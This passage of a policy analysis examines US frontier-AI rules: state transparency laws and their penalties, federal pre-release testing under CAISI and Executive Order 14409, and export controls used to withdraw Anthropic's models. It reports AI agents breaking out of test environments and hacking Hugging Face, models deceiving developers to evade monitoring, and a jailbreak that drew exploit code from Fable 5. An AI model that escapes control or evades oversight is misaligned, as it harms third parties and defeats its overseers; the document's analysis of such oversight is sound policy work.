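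Illinois's audit won't fill this gap, because an auditor can find full compliance even if the developer's framework permits a risky release. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the disclosure rules, and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These requirements should make it much harder for a developer to claim a safeguard that doesn't exist.

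### The penalties as shares of revenue

For a company at the $500 million threshold, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for a repeat violation is 0.6%. For the hypothetical developer, with $2 billion in annual revenue, the same penalties are 0.05% and 0.15%, or about four and a half and 13 hours of revenue. Failing to register in New York for a year would cost that developer $365,000, or less than 0.02% of its annual revenue, plus whatever it owed towards the state's costs.

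The maximums apply to each violation. If the developer launched without a transparency report and all three states sued, it could pay up to $3 million in total for a first violation in each. Ten separate violations in New York alone could cost it $28 million, or 1.4% of its revenue, because the last nine would each carry the higher maximum. None of the laws gives a method for counting violations, so a report with five missing summaries could count as one violation or five, which may matter more than the size of the cap.

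These fines are probably large enough to make companies publish. Writing a report costs little for a company that has already tested its model, and few executives would want a public lawsuit over a missing document. The fines may not be enough to make a company keep a promise to delay a launch. The developer's revenue averages about $38 million a week. If the new chatbot raised that by a tenth, a one-week delay would lose the developer about $3.8 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a repeat violation.

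### Hard cases

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls 10% short of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier model and needs no transparency report, even if it outperforms models that do. California's legislature anticipated this gap and found, according to AGORA's copy of the act, that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. With a computing threshold, a company can usually tell before training starts whether it will be covered, which wouldn't be possible if coverage depended on how a model did on a test of dangerous abilities.

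It is harder to determine whether the laws cover distilled models. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses its large model's answers to train a smaller model from scratch, with 2 × 10^25 operations. The statutes count the original training run and any later modifications that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If the small model is a new model, its total is a fifth of the threshold and the laws don't cover it. A regulator might argue that the large model's training should count too, because the small model got its abilities from the large one, but the statutes include no such rule. New York's earlier version covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. Since the legislature removed that clause, a court would have some reason to think that it meant to leave such models out. If the developer instead fine-tuned the large model itself, the original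 operations would count and the result would remain a frontier model.

California's and New York's laws generally don't cover a company that adapts someone else's frontier model, because they define a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only host others' models or build applications on them. This spares ordinary businesses pointless paperwork, but it also allows a company to remove the safeguards from a downloaded frontier model and offer the result to the public without having to file a report.

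The revenue test can result in lighter requirements for the developer of a more capable model. A new company could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most powerful models, yet have almost no sales. It would have to publish the basic report, but it wouldn't need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. An established business with a less capable model just above the computing threshold would need both.

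None of the statutes defines "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own criteria in its framework. If the hypothetical developer replaces its chatbot's model with one trained separately using more than 10^26 operations, it has deployed a new frontier model and needs a new report, even if the app keeps its name. If it fine-tunes the old model every two weeks, whether it needs a new report depends on its own criteria. Small upgrades could then add up to a large change without any report, unless the company compares each version with the last one it reported on, as a careful regulator might ask it to do.

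### Enforcement so far

California has apparently not brought a public case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries for the legislature and the governor, with the companies' names removed. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

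California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July breach of Hugging Face and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but neither mentions SB 53. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation and an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times higher. Bonta probably didn't use SB 53 because it contains no general duty to test models securely. He would have had to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to make a required filing.

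It is unclear whether OpenAI had anything to file. According to NPR, the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but a hack would have to cause enormous harm to qualify.

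The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Some of the 80 cases might fit. An agent that breaks out of a test environment has certainly got around a control, but it may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

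New York can't enforce its law until January, but it has been preparing. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that in September the state hired a deputy director for the RAISE Act, the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the public will be able to report suspected incidents to it. A week later, according to National Law Review, the state's attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help the office review companies' frameworks. A spokeswoman for the state would not explain how it would deal with companies that fail to register.

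New York's office may also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements without another legislative vote. For example, it could require developers to submit their frameworks or publish information after an incident.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure-first laws argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write good safety limits. Tests for dangerous abilities change quickly, and a limit that seemed sensible in 2025 could easily be useless or harmful two years later. If companies have to publish their methods, outsiders can compare them and legislators can learn which ones work before requiring any. California's legislature included a version of this argument in SB 53 and observed that voluntary reports had been inconsistent. Anthropic supported the bill, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, said it would lead to practical safeguards with real accountability,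 according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

The same article reports that Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead. So far, the states have mostly copied each other, and a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can manage the remaining differences, such as deadlines of 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, worried that the law would discourage startups. This objection is weak because the law imposes its heavier duties only on large companies, but it would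 be stronger if a later legislature lowered the thresholds.

Critics who want stricter laws have better evidence. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of breakouts by AI agents in 2026, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. SB 53 was already in force, but its short list of critical safety incidents seems to be much of the reason for the late disclosures, and a wider list would help. By August, even OpenAI wanted the law amended. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

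Better definitions would give the public more information, but somebody would still have to act on it. Bonta's lawsuit is partly encouraging because NPR reports that it draws on OpenAI's disclosures. But company lawyers may conclude from the case that they should disclose no more than the statute requires. And a lawsuit filed four months after a breach doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. Disclosure may be a reasonable compromise for a model whose risks are moderate or well understood. But if a model could help a novice kill thousands of people, it seems strange to require the developer to publish a summary of the danger and then let it decide alone whether to release the model.

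### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom seems to have moved towards this view. In September 2026, after the breakouts, he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws, with advice from the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. He released the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for every AI company, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, developers would no longer choose their own thresholds.

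The report also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, officials would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they could shut down their models. A shutdown should be feasible for a hosted chatbot, but not for a model whose weights others have already downloaded.

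Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating that work. None of the three existing laws restricts this research, although their rules on internal use might reveal some of its risks.

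Much of the plan depends on auditors whom the companies cannot influence. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to get more work. The report therefore recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Newsom had already signed two bills that create part of this system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

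Starting on 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills based on the report. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, campaigned in support of funding CalCompute, a proposed public computing service. The report suggests paying for it with a surcharge on auditors' fees. Even if the legislature acts quickly, new standards are unlikely to be ready by 1 February, so the hypothetical developer can probably plan its launch around the existing law. Planning the next model's launch around that law would be less safe.

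## Government testing before release

None of the three state laws requires developers to let outsiders test a model before launch. The federal government tests some models before release through two voluntary channels. In the first, the Commerce Department tests for several kinds of danger under agreements with individual companies. The second comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It covers only a model's ability to attack computer systems, but it also gives the government a role in choosing who gets the model first.

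### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center's core work stayed much the same, and it still tests models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The department renamed it again in 2026, to CAISSI.

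OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024. In May 2026, the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major frontier labs, a list that excludes Meta.

Under the agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently give them versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks 98 of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent. Testers learn little from the refusals about what the model knows, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. With the filter off, testers can measure the model's knowledge directly. But that result overstates what ordinary users can get,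 so testers also need the finished chatbot to judge how well its safeguards work.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. The announcement of this figure doesn't name the models or give any results, so it doesn't show whether the evaluations made any product safer.

If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and suggest changes. It can also tell other agencies, whose officials may join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support, but no power to delay or stop a release. A developer could release a model immediately after an alarming report without breaking any federal testing rule. That would be risky, though, because some of the officials who had seen the report might work for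 agencies with legal powers over the company.

### How Executive Order 14409 took shape

The order grew out of alarm about Anthropic's first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported a turf dispute over the response, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

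In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, drafted a much stricter scheme, according to a letter that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal sent to the administration in October. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, first reported the letter, and a Chinese-language article, 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, describes its contents. The draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. The senators, who rely on press reports, say officials made the scheme voluntary and narrower after executives at companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

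Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The May text allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. The June text allows up to 30 optional days, down from 135 compulsory days about a month earlier.

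The companies may have had a reasonable objection to the first draft, since four and a half months is a long wait when a developer can replace its model within weeks. But if the senators' account is right, the companies the government wanted to test had a large part in deciding how much testing there would be.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a testing scheme. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) accurately reprints the whole order.

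The order required the development of a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI). The order has no computing or revenue threshold, so a small model that is excellent at breaking into networks could be covered while a much larger one is not.

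A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting its secrets. The developer and the government can then choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early. Early access is meant to let organisations such as banks, hospitals and utilities find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals have an equally good tool. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

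The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be long before the public can use it. Many summaries wrongly say the period ends at public release, including Magnolia Tribune's own introduction and Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If a developer gave a model to partners on 1 December and to the public on 1 February, the 30 days could start on 1 November, three months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the text.

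The order provides no criteria for selecting partners, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the developer wants to include a customer and the government refuses. Early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable to a security company, so the choice of partners could affect competition among the developer's customers as well as public safety.

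The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, and called such oversight "government overreach". But the clause limits only section 3. Another part of the order preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would need another legal ground for a challenge.

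Senator Bernie Sanders called the order voluntary and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans." That fairly describes the text, because a developer can skip every step without a penalty. Companies may still feel they have to take part. According to Mondaq's analysis, a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, an official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the companies the document would stay private, though they also planned a public event to promote it.

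It is unclear how much say the companies had. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

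The public knows little about the framework's contents. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. As of September, according to CBS News, companies had no duty to publish their results or disclose that they had taken part, though Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), from the nonprofit Protect Democracy, describes the framework as covering models whose code their developers keep private. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open models. If the framework excludes open models, it leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse. But extending it might achieve little, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and have no obvious reason to join a voluntary scheme.

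Protect Democracy asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau. Within two weeks, the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance redacted. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the science office, and Ethan Klein, US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

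On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse (which the government calls GOLD EAGLE), the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

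The refusal was more informative than the 132 pages because it included an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which is dated 30 October and lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. For the legal authority, the government cites only a draft executive order of 24 May that includes discussions with government lawyers. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

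The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. So the government had treated at least one model as covered, and was clearing partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that the "joint" choice of partners means, in practice, that a developer proposes its customers and officials approve some or all of them.

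### The case for secrecy and the case against it

In the lawsuit, the government argues that disclosing the framework could cause grave damage to national security, that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the records, and that the customer lists are commercial secrets. It also claims protection for presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. The Daily Signal reports that the government has also justified withholding the framework by saying it is still evolving.

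Some of the reasons for secrecy are persuasive. A published benchmark would show attackers which abilities American officials worry about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. Customers may also have good commercial reasons to stay anonymous.

None of these reasons obviously justifies hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works. A coalition of 28 organisations made a similar argument in a 9 September letter to Trump, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The letter accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential but asked for the standards, requirements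 and structure. Its signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, so the letter does not simply reflect opposition to Trump. The claim that the material is protected as internal deliberation also looks weaker for a finished framework than for a draft order, since the protection generally covers advice given before a decision. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

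Secrecy also creates practical problems for developers and the public. The coalition warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Semafor found industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a process they know little about. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that people would not learn of potentially harmful capabilities that companies were building or testing.

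Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, before officials announced that they would not publish the framework. Their letter, released by the U.S. Senate (2026), contains nine requests. They asked who decides that a model is too risky, by what standard and under which law, and whether a company gets notice, a chance to offer technical evidence and an appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) from a fault that the developer could repair or a capability too dangerous to release. The senators favored a statute as the solution, and argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one.

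Warren and Blumenthal asked in their October letter what the government does when a model fails its tests. The answer is probably the most important fact still missing, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the framework protects the public or only lets officials see models early.

### Capacity and independence

CAISI has a budget of about $10 million, less than the hypothetical developer's revenue over two days. It can borrow experts from other agencies, but it has to keep up with several companies that each spend far more on building models than it spends on testing them. Tom's Hardware notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers have drafted bills to change this, but for now a commerce secretary could reorganise or close the centre without asking Congress.

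Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become director, then lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Chris Fall replaced Burns. A tester's links to a company can be a legitimate concern, but Burns had given up the shares, and the timing makes it look as though the dispute mattered more than any conflict of interest.

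The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and it reports informally to the White House. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its findings are sound or whether officials treat a favoured company more gently. Companies also have some power over the centre because they can withdraw from voluntary agreements. If it embarrasses them, it may lose access to their next model.

The agencies behind the executive order have more expertise, but CISA is depleted. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. The NSA has a dedicated cybersecurity directorate and is better placed to judge whether a model can break into a network. But it is also an intelligence agency with its own uses for such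 a model, so it has reasons to want early access that are unrelated to protecting the public.

### The invented release in both channels

The hypothetical developer is not one of the five companies with a CAISI agreement, and it is not required to seek one. Training its model with 3 × 10^26 operations brings it under the state laws but does not create such a requirement. If it did reach an agreement before release, it could send CAISI a version of the model without filters and learn how much information the model can give about weapons and hacking.

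CAISI can't enforce anything, but a bad result in its tests could matter under state law. If a developer had adopted Anthropic's policy as its framework and the tests showed that its model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, releasing the model without the promised classifiers could break California's and New York's laws. A developer that never asked for a government test could truthfully write in its transparency report that no government evaluators took part.

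The executive order's provisions for early access and the choice of partners might not apply to the chatbot. If the model is good at conversation and homework but only modest at finding and exploiting software flaws, it should score below the NSA's threshold and so would not be a covered frontier model. This would be true even if the model were dangerously good at biology, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Neither channel is designed to test how the chatbot treats a distressed 13-year-old.

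A developer can't be sure whether its model is above the threshold, because the threshold is secret. Models that write software well also tend to be better at finding flaws in it, so a developer that expects its model to be far below the threshold might be wrong. The developer could ask the government for a determination, though the public text gives no deadline for an answer.

If the model were covered and the developer planned a partner preview on 18 January, the government's access could begin as early as 19 December, 30 days earlier. If the developer skipped the preview and launched publicly, there would be no partner release to count back from. The withheld framework may address this case. It may also settle whether a better model that the developer puts into the same app a few weeks later needs another determination and up to 30 more days of government access, which could be longer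 than the gap between the two models.

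## Export controls used to withdraw a released model

By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 creates no mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two models it had just released, and both went offline worldwide. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching the wrong foreign recipients. It is doubtful whether that law covers a conversation with a chatbot, and no court has ruled on the question.

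### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, for selected cyberdefenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the American and British governments, private groups and the company's own staff. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the launch.

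Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached the government.

The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including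 Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot at stake. But if it was right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with other models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not describe the jailbreak, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

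Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Its older models stayed online.

On the Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers began meeting Commerce Department officials the next day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

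Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though at first it restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments in return for lifting the controls: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and inform it of malicious activity. The letter reserved the power to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal.

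### How export law can apply inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the act, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

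Exporters usually learn what needs a licence from a public list. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these private letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. The chip letters generally concerned particular buyers, whereas Anthropic's letter covered nearly all non-Americans.

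The letter could affect people in California through the deemed export rule. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. For example, if an employee of an American company shows controlled technical drawings to a French colleague on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France, even if the drawings never leave the building. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign persons, a category that excludes American citizens and lawful permanent residents.

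In the letter, Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Reuters, an export control expert said the department had never used it before. The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Either ground can support the ban only if export law controls the model and giving people access to it is an export.

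### Whether a model is controlled technology

The government has a fairly good argument that a model's weights are technology. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of some models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS does not enforce the listing. But the military-intelligence regulation covers any item subject to the export regulations, whether or not it is on the list.

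Lutnick's letter named the models themselves rather than their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says this would be the first time the department had treated a model this way. The act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. One could argue that the item is hacking tools, some of which are already controlled, and that Fable 5 contains information needed to make them. But it is hard to show that the information is necessary if many other models can supply it.

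A control limited to the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would barely have affected the public, since Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers. As Rozenshtein points out, it would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, who might be needed to repair the safeguards. The letter of 12 June also affected them, until the exemption two weeks later.

Anthropic could have replied that export law exempts software already available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defense plausible. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that using Fable 5 does not give a person the model. If that is right, the model itself was never available to the public.

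### Whether a reply releases the model

The weakest part of the government's case is the claim that giving people abroad access to a hosted model exports technology. A user types a prompt, the model runs on the company's computers, and the user receives a reply but never sees the weights, design or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that access to an ability crosses the border while the technology stays where it was.

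BIS had taken much the same view of other software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has to be revealed.

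Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when the controls ended. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have this power, since there would otherwise be little need for it. But this is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

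The text of the regulation creates a further difficulty for the ban as it applies to foreigners inside the United States. The definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code "but not object code", which is the form of a program that a computer runs. An American company may therefore give a foreigner in the United States a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, and someone who only sends questions to a program receives less than that.

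The government's best reply is that distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct something like source code from object code, which the regulation nonetheless excludes. The comparison may be slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because distillation can be automated and companies have complained of it happening on a large scale. But distillation takes a great many questions, so concern about it could justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban on one Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract.

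Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. If a reply contains instructions that someone needs to build a controlled cyber weapon, the reply may itself be technology under export rules, and the company has plainly sent it to the user. This avoids the problem of release. But it would not support Lutnick's letter as written, because the letter covered every use of the two models, and a recipe or a school essay is not technology under those rules. The theory would support a rule against dangerous replies, which Anthropic was trying to enforce with its classifiers. The dispute would then be about how well the classifiers worked.

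The government could have tried a law other than export law, but probably with no more success. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services through its sanctions against Russia, under a statute on economic emergencies. However, that statute bars controls on "informational materials", and a chatbot's replies arguably qualify, according to Harvard Law Review.

### Whether a rule about military spies can cover all foreigners

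BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* concerns the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of certain countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a short list under stricter controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The section does not cover civilians, including civilian hackers in the listed countries.

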